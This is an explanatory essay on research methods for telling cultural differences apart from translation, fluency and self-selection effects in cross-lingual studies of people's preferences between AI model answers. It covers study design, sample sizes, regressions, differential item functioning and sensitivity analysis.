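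The design also assumes that bilingual people judge much as others from their country do. Many Americans who read Hindi have Indian families, so their values may lie between those of the two countries. *Jury Duty* (2026) used five American and five mainland Chinese annotators who were fluent in both cultures, and acknowledges that this requirement probably narrowed the gap between the groups. A researcher can check for this by adding Indians who read only Hindi. Both groups of Indians see the same Hindi text, so a difference between their judgments comes from the annotators rather than the text.

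If Americans who read Hindi are too hard to find, the researcher can randomly assign Indian participants to read Hindi or English and have all the Americans read English. This design still measures the effect of language among Indians and the difference between the two countries' responses to the English text. It can't show whether the Hindi text would have had the same effect on Americans.

Even an accurate translation can change what a bilingual person prefers. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of text labels on charts, bilingual readers generally preferred more text in English and less in their native language. Comprehension doesn't seem to explain this, because in every language people understood the charts best with full text. If the tactful answer is also the shorter one, Hindi readers might choose it for its length, so the two answers should be about equally long.

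### Translate the same items twice

To see how much translation quality matters, the researcher can show half of the Hindi readers a professional translation and the other half a machine translation. Suppose 54% choose the frank answer with the professional translation and 45% with the machine translation. Machine translation then accounts for nine points of the original 15-point gap. The other six could reflect a difference in values or remaining faults in the professional translation.

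If the human and machine translations give the same result, machine translation is probably good enough for those prompts. But both translators may have lost the same pun, so the result doesn't prove that translation had no effect. Thellmann and colleagues review earlier comparisons of human and machine translation in benchmarks, which found similar model rankings on average but larger problems in languages with little training text. Those studies measured models' accuracy, and preferences may be more sensitive to translation quality.

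Professional translation costs more, and it introduces the translator's own habits. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety benchmark translated entirely by native speakers, who chose local idioms and adjusted politeness to preserve how serious a cultural offence would seem. This approach suits a local safety test but not a study of politeness.

The Korean part of the benchmark includes honorific and casual versions of the same 300 prompts. A researcher could randomly assign readers to versions like these and measure the effect of politeness, which is better than letting one translator choose the level of politeness.

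### Write prompts in every language

When all the prompts are first written in English, only the Hindi readers see translations. The researcher can instead have English speakers write half of the prompts and Hindi speakers the other half, then translate each half into the other language. The table gives invented figures for the share of readers who choose the frank answer, averaged over many prompts.

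| Readers | Prompts written in English | Prompts written in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English readers | 60% | 52% |
| Hindi readers | 45% | 53% |

Let c be the difference between the two groups when both read equivalent text, and t the number of points by which translation lowers support for the frank answer. The gap between the groups is then

c + t on prompts written in English, and c − t on prompts written in Hindi

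The two gaps in the table are 15 points and −1 point. Their average is c = 7, and half their difference is t = 8. A study that used only the English prompts would have reported a difference about twice the real one.

This calculation assumes that translation does the same damage in both directions. If translation into Hindi is worse than translation into English, part of the damage remains in c. The estimate of t also includes the effect of unfamiliar content, because a Hindi-authored prompt translated for Americans may involve an Indian family custom they don't know. The two sets of writers should therefore cover matching subjects, such as a friend's business or a loan to a cousin.

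Native speakers can also mark which prompts need local knowledge, so the researcher can analyse those separately. Thellmann and colleagues had three people in each of five languages do this for 100 exam and quiz questions. The share of questions on which all three agreed ranged from 65% in Norwegian to 91% in Estonian. The marking is therefore feasible, but it needs more than one person per language.

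Local experts don't always write prompts in the local language. For *Pluralis v0.1*, experts in six Asian countries based their prompts on local laws, religions and customs, but first wrote them in English to fit common templates such as "Should I...?" Hindi, Korean and Urdu readers therefore still get translations.

### Match the answers

Answers that a model generates separately in each language can differ greatly in quality. Parrish and colleagues used a language model to check three open models' answers to their prompts. It marked at most 1.7% of the English answers in any country as ungrammatical, but 18% to 29% of the answers to translated prompts in every country except Taiwan, where it marked 0.6%. It also found more inaccurate answers in most of the local languages than in English. These figures are rough, because the checker missed most of the ungrammatical answers in a small Malay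 sample.

To compare values, the researcher can write a frank answer and a tactful answer for each prompt, then have native speakers edit both until they are equally natural and correct. Figures, such as the number of cups a café must sell, should be the same in every language. Automatic correction is not enough, since it left many language mistakes in the Bengali answers of *JuICE*.

A separate panel should then rate the edited answers for fluency without knowing the purpose of the study. If the frank answer still scores lower, the researcher can revise it or drop the prompt. Dropping many prompts would bias the remaining set toward those where frankness sounds most natural in Hindi.

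Editing is slow and expensive, and the results can't tell a developer which model to release, because users will read unedited answers.

A cheaper alternative is to keep the good answers and make clumsy versions of some of them. If readers choose a frank answer 60% of the time when it reads well and 48% when it is clumsy, clumsiness lowers its share by 12 percentage points. The researcher can compare that drop between languages and judge whether ordinary differences in fluency could have caused the gap in preferences.

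### Ask separate questions

Annotators should first say which answer they would rather receive, and then which is more natural and which is more accurate. Asking for the overall choice first keeps the question about naturalness from drawing their attention to the wording before they choose. Precise questions also avoid the problem of translating "helpful".

People can make at least some of these distinctions. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian speakers judged computer-generated dialogues. They called 84% of the dialogues coherent, but complained that the text was too formal, seemed translated from English, or resembled the work of a "B2 level speaker" (an upper-intermediate learner). Agreement between the judges was only fair (kappa was 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency), so a study needs several ratings of each answer.

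Fluency judgements may be even less reliable in a second language. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two annotators per country rated stories for fluency, coherence and cultural relevance. Their scores correlated at 0.7 or higher for stories in Indonesian, Chinese or Arabic. For the English stories, the fluency scores correlated at only 0.2 between the Indonesian annotators and not at all between the Egyptian ones. With two people per country, personal taste could explain this, but native readers are still safer for rating fluency.

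*Pluralis v0.1* separates its questions more thoroughly than most preference studies do. Three bilingual local annotators judge each answer's quality, then whether it is safe under local conditions, and then whether it is culturally appropriate. For example, an answer that recommends giving someone a clock is safe because the gift is physically harmless, but it is inappropriate because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

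The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of who the annotators were. In India, four people rated each of the three languages. The Tamil and Hindi raters were all Hindu, while the English raters were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. In Korea, nine people from a commercial supplier judged the English set, while nine of the project's own researchers judged the Korean set. Agreement was above 0.9 in English and about 0.5 in Korean. The Korean answers may have been harder to judge, or the researchers may have disagreed more about fine points. Since the project required its annotators to be bilingual, it could easily have assigned them to languages at random.

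Separate questions about fluency and accuracy show whether they vary with preference, but not whether they cause it. Liking an answer can influence the fluency score a person gives it, so the researcher should adjust the votes using scores from the separate panel, not from the voters.

### Reword the text without changing its language

Rewording the English answers might also change which ones English readers choose. If rewording produces a gap within English as large as the gap between English and Hindi, then the English-Hindi gap is weak evidence of anything about language or culture.

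Harsh Kumar (2026), in another paper called *Lost in Translation*, measured this for stereotypes in language models. Each of 362 English items had a stereotyped continuation and a contrary one, such as "she" or "he" for a tired nurse. Each item's score comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the two continuations, without human ratings. The score is 0.5 if they are equally likely and rises towards 1 as the stereotyped one becomes more likely. Kumar tested ten models on the English items and on machine translations into seven languages.

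As a control, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English, then retested the models. This rewording typically changed a model's average score by 0.008. Translation lowered the average by 0.007 in Spanish, no more than the effect of rewording, and by up to 0.030 in Hindi. When Kumar compared each item with its own original, the drop clearly exceeded the effect of rewording in Hindi, Korean and Swahili, only just exceeded it in Arabic, Chinese and French, and did not reliably exceed it in Spanish.

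A study of people can't borrow the figure of 0.008, because it depends on the size of the test. If individual items change by a standard deviation of σ and the changes have no consistent direction, the average of n items will typically differ from zero by

σ√(2/(πn))

With σ = 0.20 and 360 items, this is 0.008. With 40 items it would be 0.025, nearly as large as the change in Hindi.

The type of rewording matters too. Round-trip translation through German left 28% of the text unchanged and typically moved the average by 0.002, compared with 0.010 for Japanese, so a researcher who chose German might conclude that wording hardly matters. Ideally, one group reads a careful paraphrase by a native writer and another reads a round-trip translation. The paraphrase measures sensitivity to wording, and the round trip measures that plus any damage from translation.

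Studies of people should also include a control in which a second sample from the same group sees the untouched text, to measure how much results on individual prompts vary by chance. Kumar's models gave exactly the same scores when tested twice, but a new group of annotators would not. If 60% of a population prefers the frank answer, two random samples of 25 people will differ by about 11 percentage points on average.

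Suppose Americans choose the frank answer 60% of the time in the original English and 56% in a paraphrase, while Hindi readers choose it 45% of the time. Rewording accounts for 4 points of the 15-point gap, which leaves 11. If Americans chose the paraphrased answer only 47% of the time, 2 points would remain, and the researcher would have little reason to report a difference between the language groups.

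Averages can also hide changes to individual items. English scores correlated at 0.48 with scores for the reworded items but at only 0.23 with scores for the translations. The correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that another model judged fully faithful, so poor translation was not the main reason. Kumar can't tell whether the models associate different things in each language or whether translation changes what an item expresses. In a preference study, Hindi and English averages could likewise be equal even if Hindi readers want more frankness than English readers on some prompts and less on others.

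Kumar also checked whether the test could find a known effect by adding artificial shifts to the scores. The test detected shifts of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but shifts of 0.02 in only 19%. A study with people could run a similar check by putting an obvious mistranslation into a few prompts. If the analysis doesn't detect those, its failure to find a subtler language effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

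### Morals from one's own culture

A study can also have people compare two texts in their own language, one of which originated in another culture. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, did this with the morals of stories. They first asked people in 14 language groups to read summaries of novels and write a one-sentence moral. New readers from the same groups then chose between pairs of morals.

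The survey covered five stories in all 14 languages and asked readers to choose between two morals at a time. Some morals came from the reader's own culture, others came from elsewhere, and some had been written for a different story. Other pairs included a moral by GPT-4o. The survey used ten kinds of comparison, had at least three readers for each combination of story and language, and collected over 2,100 choices.

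Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they were reading. They also slightly preferred morals from their own culture, and they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison.

Wu and Piper used GPT-4o to translate every moral into another language and then into the language of the survey. If they had translated only the foreign morals, clumsy wording could have put those at a disadvantage. A Czech moral shown to Czech readers was translated out of Czech and back, while a Korean one was translated into another language before Czech.

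This makes the comparison fairer, but the two morals may still differ in fluency. The Czech moral was first written in Czech, and the second translation may restore much of that wording, whereas a Korean moral has no Czech original to restore. For example, one Czech reader's moral was that even an old hand can make a mistake. If that is a familiar saying in Czech, a translator could easily return to the usual wording.

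Fluency could therefore explain at least part of the slight preference. Wu and Piper suggest that readers who chose a moral written for another story may have been responding to its polish, and that polish might help explain the popularity of GPT-4o's morals, but they didn't test this. A follow-up could have native speakers rewrite all the morals, or ask other readers which moral in each pair sounds more natural.

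Chance is another possible explanation. Each kind of comparison had about 210 choices, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points even if the choices were independent, and they weren't, because each reader judged five pairs. Wu and Piper's conclusion that readers "reliably" favour their own culture's morals is stronger than a slight preference in five stories can support.

They also checked whether translating the stories had changed the morals people wrote, using language models to measure how similar two morals were. They found no significant effect, but they could have missed a translation effect as large as the estimated effect of sharing a language and culture, which was about 0.01, because the standard error was about 0.02.

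### How many people and prompts?

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and shares near 50%. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² = 392

A total of 784 judgements is enough to compare Indians reading Hindi with Indians reading English. To test whether changing the language affects Indians and Americans differently, the researcher has to compare two differences. That comparison includes random error from four groups instead of two, so each group needs about 784 judgements, or 3,136 in total.

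These figures assume that every judgement comes from a different person. If each annotator judges m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements, the researcher has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 prompts per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The simple comparison then needs about 764 judgements per group, or 39 people.

A study needs enough prompts because the effect of language can vary between them. Changing the language may lower support for frankness by 30 points on one prompt and raise it by 10 on another. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with 31 or fewer prompts can't have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points, however many people take part. For that chance, a study with 60 prompts would need about 1,600 judgements per group, or 80 people judging 20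 prompts each.

*Jury Duty* paid its annotators $20 an hour. At that rate, 160 people working for half an hour would cost $1,600 before recruitment fees. Translating and editing 60 prompts and 120 answers could easily cost more. Using very few prompts would save money, but the result would then depend on those particular prompts.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Causes it helps rule out | Main assumption | Main cost |
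|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual people assigned to a language at random | People choosing their language; differences between texts when countries are compared in one language | Bilingual people resemble their compatriots | Finding and testing bilingual people |
| Human and machine translations of the same items | Faults found only in machine translation | The professional version doesn't share the fault | Professional translation and another group of readers |
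| Prompts written in every language and translated both ways | One group always reading translations | Translation does equal damage in both directions | Writers and translators in each language |
| Answers matched for fluency and correctness | Differences in fluency and model competence | Editing doesn't change the values expressed | Native editors and a separate panel |
| Separate questions on fluency, accuracy and preference | Different readings of "helpful"; fluency and accuracy only in part | People can judge the qualities separately | Longer sessions |
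| Text reworded in the same language | Ordinary sensitivity to wording | Rewording changes the text about as much as translation does | Another group of readers, plus a repeat of the original |

None of these designs removes differences in recruitment. The researcher should use the same supplier and selection rules in each country where possible, and match the groups on age, education and region.

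A researcher with a small budget could use 40 prompts, half written in English and half in Hindi, with a professional translation of each. Native speakers would edit one frank and one tactful answer per prompt, and five others in each language would rate their fluency. The study would need four groups:

- Indians reading Hindi
- Indians reading English, with the language assigned at random
- Americans reading the same English text
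- Americans reading a paraphrase of it

With the same assumptions about clustering, 27 people per group and 20 prompts per person would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between any two groups. The study would need 108 people and cost just over $1,000 if each worked for half an hour at $20 an hour. The researcher could compare the effect of language among Indians with the effect of paraphrasing among Americans, but the study would be too small to detect a modest difference between those effects. Without a group of Indians who read only Hindi, the results would apply only to people who can read both languages.

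## How far can the causes be separated in data already collected?

A researcher who can't run a new study has to work with whatever comparisons an existing dataset contains. Suppose three groups judged the café prompt, and these invented shares chose the frank answer:

- Americans reading English: 60%
- Indians reading English: 55%
- Indians reading Hindi: 45%

The 15-point gap between the Americans and the Hindi readers seems to split into two parts. The Americans differ by five points from the Indians who read English, and those Indians differ by ten points from the Indians who read Hindi. The researcher might conclude that a third of the gap is cultural and the rest comes from language.

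### Two missing numbers

That conclusion depends on how the Hindi readers would have judged the English text, which nobody observed. If a share h of them would have chosen the frank answer in English, the gap is

15 = (60 − h) + (h − 45)

The first part is their difference from Americans on the same text, and the second is the effect of giving them Hindi.

| Hindi readers' share if they had read English | Difference from Americans on the English text | Effect of the Hindi text |
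|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 55% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 65% | −5 points | 20 points |

The neat split assumes, as in the middle row, that both groups of Indians would have judged the English text alike. That assumption would be fair if Community Alignment had assigned languages at random. It did not, so its Hindi readers may value tact more in any language. The researcher can weight the two groups to match on age, schooling and region, but not on traits nobody recorded, such as how religious people are or what they speak at home.

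The other missing number is the share of Americans who would choose the frank answer in Hindi. Suppose it is 57%. Hindi then lowers support by only three points among Americans, and the countries differ by 12 points in Hindi, so the same 15-point gap splits into 12 points for country and three for language. Both splits are arithmetically correct, because the difference between the countries depends on the language. Without data from Americans who read Hindi, the researcher can report a five-point difference between the countries in English and a ten-point difference between the Indian groups, but can't treat them as the shares of the gap due to culture and language.

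### A regression for the choices

With many prompts, the usual tool is a mixed-effects logistic regression. For the probability P that an annotator chooses the frank answer to a prompt, it could be

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β_C·India + β_L·Hindi + β_T·Δtranslation + β_F·Δfluency + β_A·Δcorrectness + u + v + w·Hindi

"India" is 1 for Indian annotators and 0 for Americans, and "Hindi" is 1 for Hindi text and 0 for English. Each Δ is the frank answer's score minus the tactful answer's.

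| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of choosing the frank answer for a typical American reading English, when the two answers are equally good |
| β_C | Change for an Indian annotator reading the same text |
| β_L | Change when the text is in Hindi |
| β_T | Effect of one answer being better translated than the other |
| β_F | Effect of one answer sounding more natural |
| β_A | Effect of one answer being more accurate |
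| u | The annotator's own leaning towards frankness |
| v | How strongly the prompt itself favours a frank answer |
| w | How far the effect of Hindi on this prompt departs from its average effect |

With the group terms alone, the three percentages give β₀ = 0.41, β_C = −0.20 and β_L = −0.40. The last three terms in the table are random effects, so the regression estimates how widely they vary across people or prompts. Including them keeps the regression from understating the uncertainty in its estimates when one person makes many choices, or when a few unusual prompts produce most of the effect of Hindi.

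With the quality terms in the regression, β_L is the effect of Hindi when the two answers are equally well translated, fluent and correct. The data need to include Hindi pairs that come close to this. If the frank answer is nearly always clumsier in Hindi, β_L has to be extrapolated to pairs where it isn't. English originals have no translation damage, so β_T can be estimated only from differences among the Hindi items.

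The regression also assumes that Hindi would affect Americans the same way it affects Indians. Adding a term for the combination of India and Hindi would relax this assumption, but the regression would then have four coefficients, which data from three groups can't determine.

If every country has only one language, everyone with India = 1 also has Hindi = 1. The data then determine only the sum β_C + β_L, which is −0.61 in the example. The whole gap could be due to country, or all of it to language, or the country effect could be −1 and the language effect 0.39. More annotators wouldn't help, and neither would adding French annotators working in French and Italian annotators working in Italian, because each new country adds two more effects that always occur together. Some software may hide this problem by dropping one of the two terms and assigning the whole gap to the other. A Bayesian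 model with the same zero-centred normal prior on both effects will estimate each at about −0.3, although nothing in the data supports an even split.

Such a dataset can still show how differences in quality between answers affect choices, and on which prompts the gap is larger than usual.

### When adjusting for fluency misleads

Fluency is the hardest of these terms to measure. If the voters themselves rate it, controlling for their ratings can hide a real difference in values. Suppose the two answers are equally natural in both languages, but people rate whichever answer they chose as one point more natural. Then everyone with a Δfluency of 1 chose the frank answer, and everyone with −1 chose the tactful one. Among people with the same score, the groups don't differ, even if the overall gap between them came entirely from values.

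Automatic scores avoid this problem, but they may not work equally well in every language. If a program scores all Hindi text too low by the same amount, it does little harm, because the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The bigger problem is a program that is less sensitive to clumsy writing in Hindi than in English. Suppose a clumsy sentence lowers the score by 1 in English and by 0.5 in Hindi, but reduces the log-odds of the answer being preferred by 0.6 in both. An adjustment based on the English figures would remove only 0.3 of the penalty in Hindi, and the remaining 0.3 would look like a difference in values. Estimating β_F separately for each language would correct the scale, but it would also remove any real difference in how much the groups care about good prose.

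Language may also affect the choice through fluency. If the frank answer gets fewer votes in Hindi because the translation is clumsy, a regression without fluency estimates the whole effect of switching to Hindi, while one that includes fluency estimates only the part that doesn't pass through it. The second estimate is closer to what a study of values needs, provided that nothing else affects both fluency and choice. That assumption is doubtful for some prompts. Blunt advice about lending money to a parent may be hard to phrase naturally in Hindi, and may also be advice that Hindi readers don't want. The regression would then attribute some of their dislike of the advice to the wording.

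Adjusting for a measured feature may shrink a gap between groups in preference data, but this doesn't prove that the feature caused the gap, and the reduction isn't the amount that the feature explains. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for finding questions that work differently across groups, gives this warning and uses response time as an example, since a quick answer may come from someone who is fluent, guessing or bored.

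### Which prompts behave differently?

Another approach looks for particular prompts on which the language groups differ more than their general tastes would predict. This is a test for differential item functioning (DIF), with prompts as the items and, in the café example, taste for frankness as the trait. Wallin and Huang use a model of this form:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a·θ + d + δ

Here θ is the annotator's taste for frankness, d is how readily the prompt elicits the frank choice, and a is how strongly the choice reflects that taste. The last term, δ, is an extra shift for Hindi readers. If δ is zero, measurement invariance holds for that prompt.

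The simplest version, which needs no special model, sorts annotators into bands by how many frank answers they chose on the other prompts, then compares the language groups within each band. Suppose that among people who chose 12 frank answers out of 20, 70% of English readers but only 40% of Hindi readers choose the frank answer about the café. A bilingual reader should then inspect that prompt. The translator may have dropped a softening phrase, or Hindi readers may have particular views about friends and money, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

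The researcher removes flagged prompts from the count used for matching and repeats the comparison until the list of flagged prompts stops changing. The remaining prompts serve as anchors that put both groups on a common scale.

This requires many people to judge the same prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.6 in log-odds on one prompt, the penalty for clumsiness in the café example, a study needs about 175 people per language. Community Alignment reports a threshold of ten people per language for its shared prompts. With ten, a test could reliably detect only shifts of about 2.5 or more, enough to turn an even split into a majority of more than 90%.

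### A dating survey in two languages

In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) tested for DIF in a survey about AI agents that chat with matches on a dating app. Each person saw the survey in the language they used for the app, Russian for 2,385 people and English for 232. Four questions were about having one's own agent, and three were about dealing with other people's agents.

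The tests flagged two of those last three questions. One asked how people would feel if someone else's agent replied to them, and the other asked about two agents chatting before their owners joined in. On both, people using the English form chose outright rejection more often than equally receptive people using the Russian form. For the question about two agents chatting, the estimates imply that among people one standard deviation below average in receptivity, just over half would choose "strange and frightening" in English, compared with about 8% in Russian.

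The two groups seemed equally open to other people's agents until Leshchikova and colleagues corrected the comparison by letting the two flagged questions work differently in each language. The English group's average openness was then 0.20 standard deviations higher than the other group's. The English group's readiness to pick a rejecting option had apparently hidden this difference.

But this result rests on a single anchor question, about a group chat of people and agents. The other two questions about other people's agents were allowed to differ between the language groups, so only this one still linked the groups on that trait. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) published the question wording with the data for *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, and it shows that the Russian form of the anchor question has an extra rejecting option, "strange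 and frightening". If that option drew some Russian speakers away from milder answers, the English group would look more open than it is.

The estimated difference between the groups depends heavily on which question is the anchor. The lowest threshold for the question about someone's agent replying is 0.47 in English and 0.31 in Russian. If the researcher assumes that this question is the fair one, everything on the English scale moves down by 0.16. The English group's advantage then falls from 0.20 to about 0.04, and the group chat question now appears to work differently in the two languages. The question about two agents still shifts by 0.63, down from 0.79, so at least one of the two flagged questions works differently, whichever anchor is right.

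The survey also can't show why the two language groups answered differently. Leshchikova and colleagues suggest that accepting messages from an agent depends on norms about politeness and authenticity, which vary between cultures. They present this as a hypothesis, because people chose their app language and the rejecting options may carry a different emotional tone in translation. For example, the English option says "a real person" where the Russian says only "a person". The groups also differed in gender, with women making up about 16% of English-form users and 37% of Russian-form users, and the question about two agents worked differently for men and women too.

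### How many items can fail?

If only a few items are faulty, the rest make good anchors. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found far more than a few faulty items in translated exams in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* Item response theory is the family of models that includes the equation with θ. The test-takers were about 100 language models, and their answers were right or wrong, so the study doesn't directly measure human preferences.

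Dhar and colleagues compared translations of two English tests with the originals. On a set of school mathematics problems in ten other languages, 48% of the tested items were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. On a general knowledge exam in six languages, the figure was 32% overall and 69% in Swahili.

They had no items known to be sound, so they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. The 48% share of faulty mathematics items leaves out these anchors. If all the anchors are sound, the share across all mathematics items is 36%. But a stable rank doesn't prove that an item is sound, because the ranking stays the same if translation makes every item harder by the same amount.

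The same limit affects their conclusion that the instability lies in individual items rather than whole languages. Their method removes each language's overall difficulty before testing the items, so it couldn't have found a language-wide fault.

They also couldn't test whether items separated strong models from weak ones equally well in each language, because this property varied too much for items to serve as anchors. For preferences, the corresponding question is whether a choice reflects a taste for frankness as strongly in Hindi as in English. Muddled answers could weaken that link, and a test that looks only for shifts might miss the weakening.

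### A fault that every item shares

Wallin and Huang prove that no DIF test can detect a fault affecting all items alike unless the researcher adds an assumption from outside the data. Suppose clumsy Hindi lowers the log-odds of choosing each frank answer by 0.6, so that δ = −0.6 on every prompt, with a set to 1 for simplicity. Now suppose instead that the Hindi is perfect but Hindi readers' average taste for frankness is 0.6 lower. Both cases give the same probability for every possible set of choices. In either case, a DIF test would find no faulty prompts and a difference in values between the groups.

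A poor anchor can also make sound items look faulty. In an example from Wallin and Huang, five items have true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. A researcher who uses the fifth item as the anchor gets shifts of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and raises the second group's average by 0.8 to compensate. The three sound items now look worse than the two faulty ones, yet these estimates fit the data exactly as well as the true shifts do. In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, a worked example from 2024, switching the anchor from one mathematics question to another greatly changed the test results for the remaining questions.

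Several methods choose the scale automatically by assuming that most items are sound. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls this a reasonable assumption when the anchors are unknown. It works in Wallin and Huang's example because the median shift is zero. But suppose clumsy Hindi affects three frank answers out of five, with shifts of 0, 0, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. The median is then −0.6, so the method flags the two good translations and treats the damage to the others as a difference in values. Stiff writing tends to affect most answers in a language, so it tends to break this assumption.

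Choosing better anchors requires evidence from outside the votes. A researcher could use prompts whose answers an independent bilingual panel judged equally accurate, natural and frank in both languages, but the comparison would be only as reliable as the panel's judgement.

### Reading the annotators' reasons

Written explanations, such as those in Community Alignment, are a different kind of evidence. In one that Zhang and colleagues quote, an annotator preferred an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that each child develops at their own pace.

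Two coders could sort such explanations by reason, without knowing the annotator's country or language. "A friend should tell her the truth" is about values, "it reads like a form letter" is about wording, and "the number of cups is wrong" is about an error. Some explanations will need two codes. The coders also need a category for unclear cases, since "disrespectful" could refer to either the advice or the choice of pronoun. The researcher should report how often the coders agreed before they discussed their differences.

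Suppose that out of 100 Hindi readers, 55 choose the tactful answer, and 11 of those complain about the frank answer's wording. If the frank answer had been well written, its support would have been between 45%, if none of the 11 switched to it, and 56%, if all of them did. The higher figure is about the same as its support among Indians reading English. Researchers can't use the explanations to narrow that range without guessing how many of the 11 would have switched.

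The true effect of wording could also lie outside the range, because annotators may not notice fluency's indirect effects, or may give whatever reason sounds most respectable. Zhang and colleagues had auditors check the quality of the explanations, which may have encouraged careful answers but also respectable-sounding ones. Annotators who gave explanations may differ from those who didn't, so the researcher should check whether the gap between language groups is the same with and without them.

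### Does the gap shrink when the translation is good?

If bad translation causes the gap, the gap should be smaller on well-translated prompts. Bilingual people who didn't vote can score the translations, and the researcher can then sort the prompts into thirds by score and compare the gap in each. But the best-translated prompts may also be the simplest ones, on which people disagree less in any language.

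Indians who read English provide a check on this, because a bad Hindi translation can't affect them. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes, each consistent with average gaps of 15 and 5 points.

| Translation quality | Gap between Americans and Hindi readers | Gap between Americans and Indians reading English, outcome A | The same gap, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst third | 20 points | 5 points | 10 points |
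| Middle third | 15 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Best third | 10 points | 5 points | 0 points |

In outcome A, the difference between the two Indian groups falls from 15 points to 5 as the translations improve, which suggests that translation matters. In outcome B, that difference stays at 10 points, and the shrinking gap between Americans and Indians comes entirely from the prompts, since the two nationalities also agree more on the better-translated prompts when both read them in English.

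A gap that doesn't shrink is weaker evidence than it seems, because the panel's scores may be too rough to sort the prompts properly, or even the best third may read stiffly. Where a model wrote the answers directly in each language, the panel should score how natural and correct they are instead of translation quality.

### What a sensitivity analysis should report

Each of these methods relies on an assumption that the data can't confirm, so the researcher should show how the result changes with the assumption. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with different plausible anchors, matching scores and restrictions, and reporting any differences in the results instead of choosing the best-fitting model. In the dating survey, this would mean giving both 0.20 and 0.04 as estimates of how much more open the English group is.

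A preference study should first report the unadjusted gap in percentage points, with its margin of error. It should then report the gap without adjusting for fluency, adjusting with the independent panel's scores, and adjusting with an automatic score. Percentages are easier to compare than coefficients, because adding a term to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when that term is unrelated to the groups.

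The margins of error should also allow for the choice of anchors. As *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out, anchors selected from the data are not guaranteed to be sound, and later tests may produce false positives more often than their stated rate. Repeating the whole procedure, including anchor selection, on many random resamples of the annotators gives a more realistic margin, though it can't correct a fault that all the items share.

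The most useful figure is how large an unmeasured fault would have to be to explain the whole result. In the 60/55/45 example, the gap between Americans and Hindi readers is 0.61 in log-odds. A fault shared by the frank answers in Hindi would remove the gap if it lowered their support by that amount. In the earlier example of a new study, a deliberately clumsy rewrite lowers support from 60% to 48%, a drop of 0.49 in log-odds. Native readers can judge whether the frank answers in Hindi are somewhat clumsier than that rewrite, relative to the tactful ones, as they would have to be for clumsiness alone to explain the gap.

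The researcher can treat self-selection the same way. For the Hindi text to explain all 15 points, the people who read it would have had to choose the frank answer 60% of the time if they had read the English instead, five points more often than the Indians who did read English. That is unlikely if people more comfortable in Hindi tend to be more traditional and traditional people prefer tact. A survey that asked similar people directly about frankness could help check this.
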